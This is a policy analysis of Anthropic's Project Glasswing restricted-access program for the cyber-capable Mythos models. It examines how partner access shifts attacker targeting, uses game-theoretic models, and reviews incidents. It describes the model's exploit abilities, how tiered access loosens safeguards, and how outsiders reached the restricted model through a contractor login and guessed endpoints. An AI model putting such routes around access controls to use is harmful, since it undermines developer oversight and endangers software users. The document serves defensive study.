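# How restricted early-access programs for dangerous AI capabilities change who adversaries attack

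## Restricted access to dangerous AI models and what partners hold

Developers usually sell a new AI model to anyone who will pay. A few recent models are so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that their developers first released them only to selected organizations, mostly ones that write or defend widely used software. This arrangement is called a restricted-access program, and the selected organizations are its partners. It is based on the idea of differential access, which means shaping who gets a capability, and when, so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do.

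A restricted-access program may also change whom attackers target. Its partners hold something that spies and criminals want, and some of their names are public. Attackers could target those partners, the smaller firms that supply them, or organizations that have no restricted access but may run the same software. Researchers warned in 2025 that defenders with special access would become valuable targets. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the main program so far, began only in April 2026, so there is little direct evidence, and much of the argument has to rest on older cases of shared secrets and stolen technology.

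### Flaws, patches and embargoes

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, for example to crash a machine or take control of it. An exploit is the code or technique for doing so. The software's developer releases a patch to fix the flaw, but it protects only the machines on which it is installed. Until a patch exists, the vulnerability is a zero-day, and keeping software up to date does not protect against it.

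People who find flaws in other people's software usually follow a practice called coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately to the maintainer (the company or volunteer responsible for the program), the maintainer writes a patch, and the details become public later. The agreed period of secrecy before publication is called an embargo. According to the May 22 update in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the industry's convention is to publish 90 days after discovery or, if a patch arrives sooner, about 45 days after the patch. The delay after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers can read about the flaw. A published flaw usually gets a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the industry's shared catalog.

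During an embargo, a few people know how to break into software that millions may be running. Anyone who steals from them gets a zero-day without having to find it. A shorter embargo leaves the thief less time, but if the maintainer misses the deadline, the details are published before the flaw is fixed. Anthropic recently accepted more of that risk when it cut its disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for all others, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The 30-day limit starts in January 2027, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

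### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, launched Project Glasswing and announced Claude Mythos Preview. It did not plan to release this general-purpose model to the public because of the model's skill at attacking software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine.

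Defenders and attackers both look for vulnerabilities, defenders to fix them and attackers to exploit them. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic called cybersecurity "inherently dual use" for this reason. A developer can put filters in front of a model to block harmful requests, but in May Anthropic judged that no company, itself included, had built filters strong enough for a model like Mythos. In June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months, so withholding Mythos could give its partners only a short head start.

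In April, Anthropic named eleven outside partners: the technology companies Apple, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom; the network equipment maker Cisco; the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access, but Anthropic did not name them. On June 2, it added about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, identifying only some of their industries, such as power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. It said that each would have to meet its security requirements before receiving access.

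The launch announcement identified about one in eighteen of the roughly 200 partners. Other names have come out a few at a time. Anthropic cited Cloudflare's results in May. The Financial Times reported that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Here, a "named partner" is any partner whose membership is public, however it became public.

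Anthropic has since widened access in two ways. In August it put Mythos 5, the successor model, behind security products that return only a limited output, such as a list of suggested patches. This is mediated access: the customer benefits from the model but cannot direct it freely. Anthropic's reasoning, in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), was that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user can steer the model directly. Then, on October 6, it opened an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three access tiers. An access tier is a level of access with its own rules on who qualifies, what the model will do for them, and how the developer watches their use. The Hacker News, in *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), described the three:

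- Defense Access covers work such as responding to incidents and taking malware apart.
- Red Team Access adds authorized penetration testing, which means simulated attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them.
- Specialized Access has the fewest safeguards. The existing Glasswing partners went into this tier.

### Flaws found and fixed

Partners mainly search their own software, and they privately fix most of the flaws they find. Anthropic wrote in May that after one month, most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws, and that together they had found more than ten thousand. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. In October, Anthropic reported that partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities from April to July, and that its own scans of open-source software had found another 5,500. More than 33,000 of the combined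 total have so far been rated high or critical. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the numbers come from a survey of only some partners.

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it has found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that the open-source work is the only part outsiders can measure, because the dashboard omits flaws that Microsoft or Cisco quietly patch in their own products. The November figures below come from that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures come from Anthropic's update and from Coopersmith (2026), who copied the early totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

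| Open-source findings | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |

The share of flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without one nearly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Six outside security firms check candidate flaws for Anthropic. By November they had confirmed 6,009 as real, of which 1,862 had been sent to maintainers. Some of the rest are duplicates or flaws that maintainers already knew about, but many are real bugs that nobody has yet reported, for lack of capacity.

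The security company VulnCheck is much harsher in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts 217 fixes, the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, which is well below the dashboard's own total. VulnCheck also took about 1,650 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. This seems mistaken, because according to the glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that two of Anthropic's own findings turned out to be the same bug.

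VulnCheck also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two of them. One would expect more if the program's findings were leaking on a large scale. But this is weak evidence against a leak, because the count covers only flaws that are already public and credited to Anthropic. The theft of one partner's private findings would hardly affect it.

### What a partner holds

Four things at a partner might interest an attacker, and they differ in how long they stay useful after a theft.

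The first thing partners hold is working access to the model. They reach Mythos over the internet, through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they have an account and its credentials but no copy of the model. A test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, gives some idea of how useful a privileged account would be to an attacker. From an ordinary account, the safeguards blocked all 50 cyber tasks at the first prompt. They blocked 46 with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access. With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it completes without safeguards. A stolen Red Team account would therefore be very useful to an attacker, but a stolen Defense account, on this measure, would not. Anthropic can shut down either account once it notices the theft. Unauthorized users did gain access to Mythos in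 2026.

Partners also hold records of unpatched flaws, which can reveal a lot if stolen. Anthropic's records of open-source findings, for example, include the affected version of the code, the flaw's location, a technical description, and the steps to reproduce the problem. Until the embargo ends, Anthropic publishes only a cryptographic hash of each record, a kind of fingerprint that lets it prove later what it knew without revealing the contents now. A developer can revoke an account but not a stolen record, which loses its value only as patches come out and users install them. In the spring, patches for the high- and critical-severity bugs that Mythos finds took two weeks to write on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

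Such records are also held by people and firms that aren't on the list of partners. These include the six firms that check Anthropic's findings, the maintainers who receive the reports, and third parties that partners have brought in to sort through what the model finds. An attacker could therefore get some of the records without breaking into a partner such as Apple.

Exploit code is more useful to a thief than a description of a flaw, because the thief doesn't have to work out how to exploit it. Mythos wrote an exploit for wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge the certificates browsers use to recognize genuine sites, and so run a fake bank website that looked legitimate. The maintainers have since patched the flaw. Partners who use the model for penetration testing will probably accumulate similar exploits.

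Finally, partners hold assets that were already worth stealing before Mythos was known. JPMorganChase has its customers' money and financial records. Amazon Web Services runs computer systems for other companies, and CrowdStrike's software is installed inside its clients' networks, so a break-in at either could let attackers reach many more victims.

### Four claims, and why they are hard to test

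The worry that restricted access draws attackers is really several claims, which people tend to run together.

1. Access makes an organization more worth attacking than it was.
2. Publishing the organization's name tells attackers something they did not know.
3. Attacks on partners then rise. If access or its publication is the cause, this is concentration.
4. Attacks on other organizations change as a result. One form of this is displacement, in which attackers move to other targets because the first have become harder or less rewarding.

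Any of these can hold without the next. A partner may become a richer prize and still suffer no more attacks, because it has used Mythos to close its holes and breaking in now costs more. Publication may add nothing, since few attackers needed an announcement to guess that Microsoft would be among the first to receive a tool for securing critical software. For a regional water company the name would be real news. But the water companies are in the group that Anthropic did not name. Publication should matter least for the partners whose names are known, and for the rest there is little public information to study. (Whether names should be public at all is a separate dispute.)

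Restricted access could help or harm outsiders. They benefit when a partner fixes a product they also use. But attackers may turn to them if the partners are too hard to attack, or may study a new patch to find the vulnerability it fixes and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it.

The main difficulty in testing any of this is establishing how often these organizations would have been attacked anyway. Anthropic picked its partners for their importance. It wrote in June that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Apple, Microsoft and the other launch partners were prime targets long before April. When it launched a wider security effort in October, Anthropic (2026) noted that state-sponsored groups had spent years gaining footholds in systems across many sectors. An intrusion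 discovered at a partner this winter may therefore have begun before Project Glasswing did.

A handful of incidents can prove little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that each of the eleven named outside partners normally has one publicly known serious incident every two years. If the program had no effect, one would expect between three and four incidents among them over the eight months from April to early December, with about an 8 percent chance of seven or more. If the program had doubled the rate, there would still be a 40 percent chance of six or fewer, too few to distinguish confidently from ordinary bad luck. This calculation assumes that the incidents are independent and that the old rate is known exactly. Neither assumption is true, and both errors make the real uncertainty larger.

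Comparing attacks on partners before and after April does not easily isolate the program's effect, because other things also changed in 2026, including the spread of capable models to attackers. Comparing partners with non-partners introduces selection bias, because the program took in so many of the largest targets. Partners with better tools may also notice attacks they would once have missed, so recorded attempts could rise while successful break-ins fall.

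Anthropic reported in May that Mythos had helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent wire transfer of $1.5 million. The fraudster had taken over a customer's email account and made spoof phone calls. A simple tally of attacks on partners after the launch would include this case, even though nothing about it suggests that the fraudster knew or cared what model the bank had.

Better evidence has to come from what intruders do during an incident. If they ignore customer records and go straight for Mythos credentials or the list of unpatched flaws, they probably targeted the partner because of its access to the model. Investigators seldom publish that sort of detail.

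An attack on a partner is also different from a leak. An adversary may attempt an attack and fail. Program material can leak without any attack, as when an employee sells a bug report or a contractor shares a login. The bank was attacked but, as far as anyone has reported, nothing leaked. A leak may also mostly harm outsiders who run the flawed software, while the partner is safe because it patched early. A record of leaks therefore shows that the material is valuable and hard to contain, but not whether attacks on partners have risen.

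Later use of a flaw doesn't prove a leak either. Attackers have exploited two of the flaws Anthropic found, one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in Rejetto's HTTP File Server. They could have learned of either flaw from a leak or from the published fix, or found it themselves.

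## What models of attacker choice predict

The few incidents so far can't settle whom a restricted-access program puts at risk, but theory can narrow down what to expect. Researchers have built many models of how an attacker chooses among targets, mostly with burglary, terrorism and computer crime in mind. A common starting point is that the attacker picks the target with the highest expected payoff:

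payoff = (chance of success × value of success) − cost of trying

Value here means value to the particular attacker. A list of unpatched flaws may be very valuable to a spy but of very little use to someone who steals card numbers.

Giving a partner access to a restricted model can change every term in the attacker's calculation. It raises the value of attacking that partner. If the partner uses the model to fix its own systems, the attack is less likely to succeed, and the attacker may also have to spend longer looking for a way in. Publishing the partner's name changes what the attacker believes about the value, but doesn't directly change any of the terms.

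### A worked example

Suppose an attacker can carry out only one attack and must choose between a large software company and a smaller firm that runs its products. The software company joins a restricted-access program, and the smaller firm does not. The numbers are invented, and their units are arbitrary.

| Target | Value | Chance of success | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
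| Company before the program | 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Company as a named partner, same defenses | 18 | 0.2 | 1 | 2.60 |
| Any of ten similar firms, one of which secretly has access | 10.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.16 |
| Company as a named partner, better defenses | 18 | 0.12 | 1 | 1.16 |

Before the program, the attacker chooses the outsider, which is worth less than the company but is much easier to break into. Access adds 8 to the company's value. Once the attacker knows about the access, the payoff from attacking the company rises to 2.6 and the attacker switches targets, which is an example of concentration.

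The last two rows show two ways of preventing it. If the attacker knows only that one firm in ten has access, each firm has a 10 percent chance of holding the extra 8. That adds just 0.8 to the expected value of attacking any of them, and the attacker stays with the outsider. If everyone knows who the partner is, the partner can get the same result by using the model to cut the chance of success from 20 to 12 percent. With both secrecy and better defenses, the payoff would be 1.02, hardly more than before the program. (This assumes that the attacker cannot tell which of the ten firms is better defended.)

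These results depend on the numbers chosen. The attacker switches only if access adds more than 2.5 to the company's value. Hiding among three similar firms is not enough to change the attacker's choice, since the payoff is then 1.53, but hiding among four is enough. A named partner has to reduce the attacker's chance of success to below about 14 percent to change the choice.

Let V be the company's original value to an attacker, A the value that access adds, and p and q the attacker's chances of success before and after the company joins the program. If the cost of an attack stays the same, joining makes the company a less attractive target only if q × (V + A) is smaller than p × V. In this example, access raises the company's value by 80 percent, so the attacker's chance of success must fall by more than 44 percent, to below 11 percent.

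Nobody knows the real size of A. It probably varies a lot between access tiers and between attackers.

The attacker's payoff from attacking the outsider can also rise or fall, depending on how quickly the outsider installs the partner's fixes. Suppose the partner fixes a product they both use. If the outsider installs the patch and its chance of being breached falls from 50 to 30 percent, the payoff drops to 0.7, and the partner becomes the best target again despite its better defenses. But if the outsider is slow to patch and the attacker learns the flaw from the fix, the chance may rise to 60 percent and the payoff to 1.9, which draws the attacker toward the outsider.

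### Protecting targets in the open

The defender in the example does not respond to the attacker, but game-theoretic models include that response. In a Stackelberg security game, a defender first commits to a plan for protecting several targets. An attacker then studies the plan and chooses where to strike. The plan is usually random, so the attacker can learn how often guards cover each target but not where they will be on a given day.

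*Stackelberg Security Games* (Sinha, Fang and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and two guards. The attacker gains 1, 2, 4 or 10 by hitting the respective targets when they are unguarded, and loses 1, 4, 4 or 5 when they are guarded. The defender's best plan is to guard the targets one-half, one-third, one-half and two-thirds of the time, respectively. The attacker's expected gain is then zero at every target. At the fourth, a one-third chance of winning 10 cancels a two-thirds chance of losing 5. These games usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets chooses the one that suits the defender best, which here is the first. Los Angeles International Airport began using such games to place checkpoints in 2007, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used them to assign marshals to flights since 2009.

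In these games, publicly announcing a plan before the attacker moves never hurts the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) explain in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that she could always announce the plan she would have followed in secret, and may find a better one. In one small example, a player gets a payoff of 2.5 by publicly committing to a coin toss between two moves, but only 1 if both sides move at once. Korzhyk and colleagues also prove that in many security games, the best plan against an attacker who watches is also a good reply to one who doesn't. The main condition is that a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. In those games, the defender doesn't have to know how closely the attacker is watching.

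Security games assume that protecting a target always makes attacking it less rewarding. Access to a model like Mythos may do the opposite, because it helps a company defend itself but is also worth stealing. The games support announcing that a company has fixed hundreds of flaws, but not that it holds credentials for a dangerous model, which would show attackers that it has something to steal. A list of named partners reveals both, so these games don't justify making such lists public.

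### Protection that moves the attack

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender who divides protection among several locations without knowing what the attacker wants. The attacker sees how the protection is divided, multiplies the value of each location by the chance of success there, and attacks the location with the highest product. Bier (2005) explained the model in plain language in an earlier report of the same name.

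In the basic model, the attacker always attacks somewhere, so protecting one location makes an attack on another more likely. The attacker's choice depends only on the ratio between the chances of success at different locations. If a program halved the chance of success at every organization, this attacker would pick the same target as before, though the attack would fail more often.

A defender can make a minor site too secure, because an attacker with almost no chance there will probably attack a major site instead. The defender might do better to leave the minor site a little weaker. Bier gives the example of an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 stories invulnerable. If terrorists attack 99-story buildings instead, the owners of the taller buildings are safer, but society has gained very little.

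Deflected attacks create a conflict between defenders. A company that protects itself considers the attacks it avoids, but it has little reason to consider the ones it deflects to others, such as a hospital. Each defender's spending pushes the others to spend more, leading to a costly "security race". Bier and colleagues therefore find that one central defender does better than many separate ones. A developer that decides who gets access to its model is somewhat like a central defender. It could consider the effect on outsiders when it chooses partners, whereas the partners have less reason to do so.

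But much of the work in Project Glasswing protects more than one site. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, the fix protects every customer who installs the update. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, distinguishes defenses that protect a single site from measures such as border control and intelligence, which protect all sites if they work. A patch for a widely used product mostly belongs to the second kind. This suggests that attackers will shift to other targets mainly when partners use the model to secure their own networks, and much less when partners repair software that outsiders also use.

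Displacement is also not inevitable. Bier adds an opportunity cost, which is what the attacker gives up by attacking, so the attacker acts only if the best target is worth more than that. Suppose the attacker in the worked example could earn 2 by doing something else. The attacker would then never have attacked the outsider, at 1.5, or the company before it joined the program. The only target worth attacking is the named partner with its old defenses, at 2.6. The program has therefore created an attack that would not otherwise have happened anywhere, which is concentration without displacement.

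Even if displacement happens, it may be almost invisible. Bier points out that when there are many similar targets, an attacker is very unlikely to pick any particular one. Suppose better defenses at the partners push 100 attacks a year onto 50,000 outsiders. That is one extra attack a year for every 500 outsiders, too few for most of them to notice. Among about 200 partners, the same 100 attacks would have been obvious, at about one for every two partners.

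### When it pays to hide

In Bier's model, a defender who has spread protection sensibly does better by making it public, because the attacker then avoids the strongest and most valuable locations. Bier lists exceptions, several of which resemble a restricted-access program. Secrecy can help when protection is scarce and cannot be divided, which is why airlines don't reveal which flights carry an air marshal, or when the attacker doesn't know which targets are valuable. It can also help because some hackers like systems that are hard to break into, so telling them about a system's defenses makes it more attractive.

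The second exception matters most here. If the attacker is unsure what a site is worth or how weak it is, the defender's choices can reveal it. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, modeled this dilemma. Extra protection at a very vulnerable site reduces the damage from an attack, but also suggests to the attacker that the site is vulnerable. Powell found that the defender should usually protect sites as though it knew nothing about their weaknesses, which he calls pooling. This holds when an extra dollar does no more good at a vulnerable site than at a strong one. If it does more good there, the need to protect the site may outweigh the need for secrecy.

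For an AI model that searches for flaws, the exception seems more likely to apply than the rule, because a few weeks of searching will probably turn up more in old, neglected code than in code that experts have already checked many times. That is a reason to give the weakest organizations access even if choosing them reveals their weakness to attackers. A developer could still pool weak and strong organizations in a different way, by offering access to every water company in a region. Attackers then could not tell from membership which companies had the worst software.

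Visible protection can also reveal value, as when an expensive lock leads burglars to expect valuable property behind it. *Private Protection against Crime when Property Value is Private Information* (2012) shows that owners may therefore buy too little protection, even after accounting for the burglars that protection diverts to other targets. By the same reasoning, an obscure but important supplier might turn down early access if it meant appearing on a public list.

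*Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) compares three options for a defender: tell the truth, say nothing, or lie. *Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extends the comparison to repeated encounters. If the attacker already knows what kind of defender he faces, and honesty costs no more than secrecy, honesty is at least as good. Secrecy or deception can be better when the defender knows something the attacker doesn't, because it lets a valuable or poorly protected defender look less worth attacking.

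Secrecy would therefore protect an obscure partner more than it would protect Microsoft, because attackers could mistake a small industrial supplier with access for a competitor that has none. This protection may not last. In one version of the model by Zhuang and colleagues, the attacker learns after each round what the defender did, so deception works for only one round. Intruders who get into an unnamed partner's network may likewise find out within hours that it has access.

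Guo, An and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, use an example to show how secrecy can work even against an attacker who expects it. A police station protects three districts and has either one patrol or two, with equal probability. The attacker can gain 12 in district A or B and 2 in district C, and the police lose whatever the attacker gains.

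With one patrol, the police cover A and B half the time each and expect to lose 6. With two patrols and full openness, they have to spread over all three districts and expect to lose 1.5. Suppose the stronger force instead hides its second patrol in plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol and cannot tell which force he is facing. An attack on A or B has an average payoff of 3, compared with 2 for C, so he attacks A or B. The stronger force has covered both and loses nothing, and the weaker force is no worse off.

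The result flips if the police gain 8 from catching the attacker in district C. The stronger force can then use openness to steer him there and expect to gain 0.5, instead of the zero it gets from hiding. Guo and colleagues conclude that secrecy is best when the two sides' interests are almost exactly opposed. Openness is better when the attacker would accept a target that the defender would prefer him to choose.

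A defender can also reveal only part of what it knows. *Information Disclosure as a Means to Security* (Rabinovich, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) describes a ranger who knows where two rhinos are grazing and gives public interviews that a poacher follows. By choosing how vague to be, the ranger can persuade the poacher that the rhinos are probably guarded, without revealing where she will be. This helps greatly in some games, but if the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the ranger can't do better than saying nothing.

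When Anthropic expanded its program in June, it named industries but not most of the organizations, which is a kind of partial disclosure. Using the worked example, suppose a sector has 1,000 similar firms and 20 have access. An attacker who knows this would value each firm only 0.16 more and expect a payoff about 0.03 higher from attacking it. That should hardly change anyone's choice of target. The disclosure should also do little to deter attackers, because 98 percent of the firms are no better defended.

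### Attackers who choose differently

So far the attacker could make only one attack. A large criminal group or a state can attack many organizations at once, and if it had no limit on staff or money, it would attack every target with a positive payoff. In the worked example, it would attack both the company and the outsider, with or without the program. Access would matter only for organizations that had not been worth attacking before. For example, a small utility with a value of 2, a 30 percent chance of success and a cost of 1 has a payoff of −0.4, so attackers leave it alone. If they learn that access has added 8 to its value, the payoff rises to 2. With this kind of attacker, one would expect the program to add attacks mainly on small, little-known partners, not on Apple or Microsoft.

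Real groups are probably in between, with many targets but a limited number of skilled people. Game theory is less helpful here, because Korzhyk and colleagues found that once an attacker can hit several targets at once, the defender's best plan against an attacker who is watching is often no longer a good reply to one who isn't. The defender then has to know how much the attacker can see.

Some states may want only program material. An intelligence service like this, which values the material at 8 in the example, has no reason to attack an ordinary outsider, however easy the attack. Attacking a named partner with its old defenses has a payoff of 0.6. Better defenses reduce the payoff to slightly below zero, so the service would shift its attack to another partner with the same material and weaker defenses. The more partners there are, the more choice it has. If it valued the material at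 50 instead of 8, attacking even the better-defended partner would have a payoff of 5.

Most online criminals care much less about who the victim is. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) distinguishes attacks that take little more effort to send to a million people than to a thousand, such as mass phishing, from attacks that need work on each victim. A criminal who scans the whole internet for an unpatched server has no use for a list of partners, because the scan will reach them anyway and they will be vulnerable only if they haven't patched.

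When an attack takes separate work on each victim, finding the right victims is a large part of the effort. Herley shows how hard this becomes when good targets are rare. Suppose one target in 10,000 is worthwhile, and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off. He then needs a visible trait that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among the rest. Few traits are that informative, and he will miss most of the good targets.

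Being on a published list of partners is that kind of trait. If 200 partners were hidden among 100,000 similar organizations, the same attacker would need a sign of membership that was 25 times as common among partners as among the rest. Once he has the names, he doesn't need such a sign. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, targeted attackers need value to be both visible and concentrated in a few targets. A restricted program that publishes its partners' names meets both conditions, because only a few organizations have access and attackers can see which ones they are.

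A criminal who knows the partners' names still has to turn a break-in into money. Herley points out that stolen bank passwords sell for a fraction of a cent per dollar in the account, because banks can reverse most transfers. A revocable login for a restricted model might sell for just as little, though a record of an unpatched flaw would probably sell for more. The extra value of 8 could therefore be close to zero for many criminals and much higher for a spy, so spies would probably react to a partner list more than criminals would.

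The formula also treats each organization as a separate target, although many attackers come in through a supplier. Suppose a contractor helps a partner sort bug reports and holds half of the partner's program material, and that half is worth 4 to an attacker. The contractor's own data is worth 2, the chance of success is 40 percent and the cost is 0.5. The payoff is 1.9, which beats both the outsider at 1.5 and the better-defended partner at 1.16. The partner's strong defenses have moved the attack to the contractor, but the attacker still gets much of what he wanted. Suppliers that serve several partners are worth even more to attackers. The security research firm Securosis made this point about the break-in at RSA, a maker of login tokens. The break-in gave the attackers a head start against every defense contractor that used RSA's tokens.

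Finally, attackers make mistakes, have incomplete information and dislike risk. Qian, Haskell and Tambe argue in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* that some attackers, including terrorist groups, prefer a safer payoff to a larger but less certain one. In the worked example, that preference would make the outsider a more attractive target, since 50 percent of attacks on the outsider succeed, compared with 12 percent of attacks on a partner.

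Sinha and colleagues describe models in which attackers are more likely, but not certain, to choose better targets. Under a standard rule of this type, with an invented value for how sensitive the attacker is to payoffs, the company in the worked example would receive 38 percent of attacks before the program and the outsider 62 percent. The company's share would rise to 75 percent if it became a named partner with its old defenses, and to 42 percent if it also improved them. This gradual shift seems more realistic than a sudden switch. It also means better defenses might reduce concentration without removing it, and a real effect could be small enough to miss.

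### Telling the predictions apart

Each prediction implies a different pattern of attacks. The table compares partners with outsiders of similar size and importance.

| Prediction | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Access makes partners more attractive | Intruders at partners look for model credentials and bug records | Intruders want the same things at partners and at similar outsiders |
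| Publishing names adds to the risk | Attempts rise after a partner's name comes out, most of all at little-known partners | Attempts rise equally at named and unnamed partners |
| Better defenses push attackers to outsiders | A group fails at partners and then attacks similar outsiders | The group stops, or break-ins fall among outsiders too |
| Suppliers become the way in | Intruders at contractors look for partners' program material | Contractors with and without program work suffer equally |
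| Keeping membership secret protects partners | Unnamed partners face fewer attempts to steal program material than similar named ones | Attackers seek out program material at unnamed partners just as often |

Timing offers one of the better tests of whether publishing partners' names draws attacks, because some partners had access for a while before they were named. If attempts rise when a partner gets access, publication cannot be the cause, though a leak of the partner list could be. Publication is a more likely cause if attempts rise only after the partner is named. The gap between access and publication would have to be long enough to measure, and the developer must not have timed the announcement around something that also affects attacks, such as news of a major flaw.

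Decoys could give a more direct answer. Bier mentions honeypots, fake targets that defenders set up to fool intruders. Partners and similar organizations outside the program could plant fake credentials for a restricted model in their networks and record how often intruders try to use them. A higher rate at named partners than at unnamed ones would suggest that publication draws attackers who want access. The comparison would have to count attempts per intrusion as well as in total, because a famous company attracts more intruders of every kind.

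## Incidents around restricted AI models since April 2026

The public record is a few incidents, most of which journalists pieced together from unnamed sources. In the best-documented one, unauthorized users reached Mythos through one of Anthropic's own contractors. As of early December 2026, there are no public reports of a break-in at a partner by intruders seeking Mythos access or unpatched findings. Nobody has published the results of a decoy test, or a count of attacks on partners before and after their names became public.

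### Access through a contractor

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a handful of people began using Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), relying on documents and one unnamed person. The users belonged to a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

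The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that served Anthropic (The Decoder, *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*). They guessed the model's web address from the pattern of Anthropic's other addresses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, traced part of that knowledge to an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that helps train AI models. As far as anyone has reported, the group did not have to defeat any technical defense.

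Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*, which summarizes reporting by the news agency AFP, adds that the environment was a development system for outside vendors, separate from the systems for paying customers. The contractor's name has not been made public.

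How the group lost access is poorly documented. It could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story on April 21. AI Pulse's *White House Suspected of China Link in Anthropic AI Export Restrictions* (2026), a summary of an article in The Verge, mentions that the group had access for two weeks before losing it, which would put the cutoff at about the time of Bloomberg's story. Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly when or how it ended the access, or what its investigation found.

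The victim was therefore a supplier to the developer, and no named partner or partner's supplier was reported to be involved. The list of partners is very unlikely to have helped the group, since its members used a contractor's login and got in on the day the list appeared. They were already looking for unreleased models and could have known about this one, because Fortune had revealed its existence earlier after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database.

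In the April incident, the group had a member at the contractor, so that was the easiest way in, however well Apple or Cisco was defended. Nothing suggests that the group turned to the contractor because a partner had become too hard to break into, as the attacker did in the previous section's worked example.

The group seems to have meant little harm. It used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg's account as relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). That account relies on what the group and Bloomberg's source told and showed the reporters. Anthropic presumably has records of the users' requests to the model, but it hasn't published them.

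The incident became public because members of the group showed Bloomberg the access they had. Anthropic has not said whether its own monitoring had noticed them during those two weeks. A foreign intelligence service with the same login would not have gone to the press, and the public might never have learned of its access.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Some invented numbers show why he could be right. Suppose 2,000 people can reach the model and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of letting a stranger in. There is then an 18 percent chance of at least one leak in a year. With four times as many people, the chance is 55 percent. (Anthropic's June expansion roughly quadrupled the number of partner organizations,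 though the number of people with access may have grown more slowly.)

Lindner said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too, but this is a guess. The April incident shows that one careless or disloyal contractor was enough to let outsiders in. It gives no evidence about whether anyone else got in the same way.

### The suspected Chinese access

In June, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Fable 5 is a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Unnamed officials later linked the decision to China. Several accounts have conflated these events.

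| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Anthropic announces about 150 more organizations in Project Glasswing |
| June 4 | SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, announces that it has joined |
| Soon afterward | The White House asks Anthropic to revoke SK Telecom's access, and Anthropic complies |
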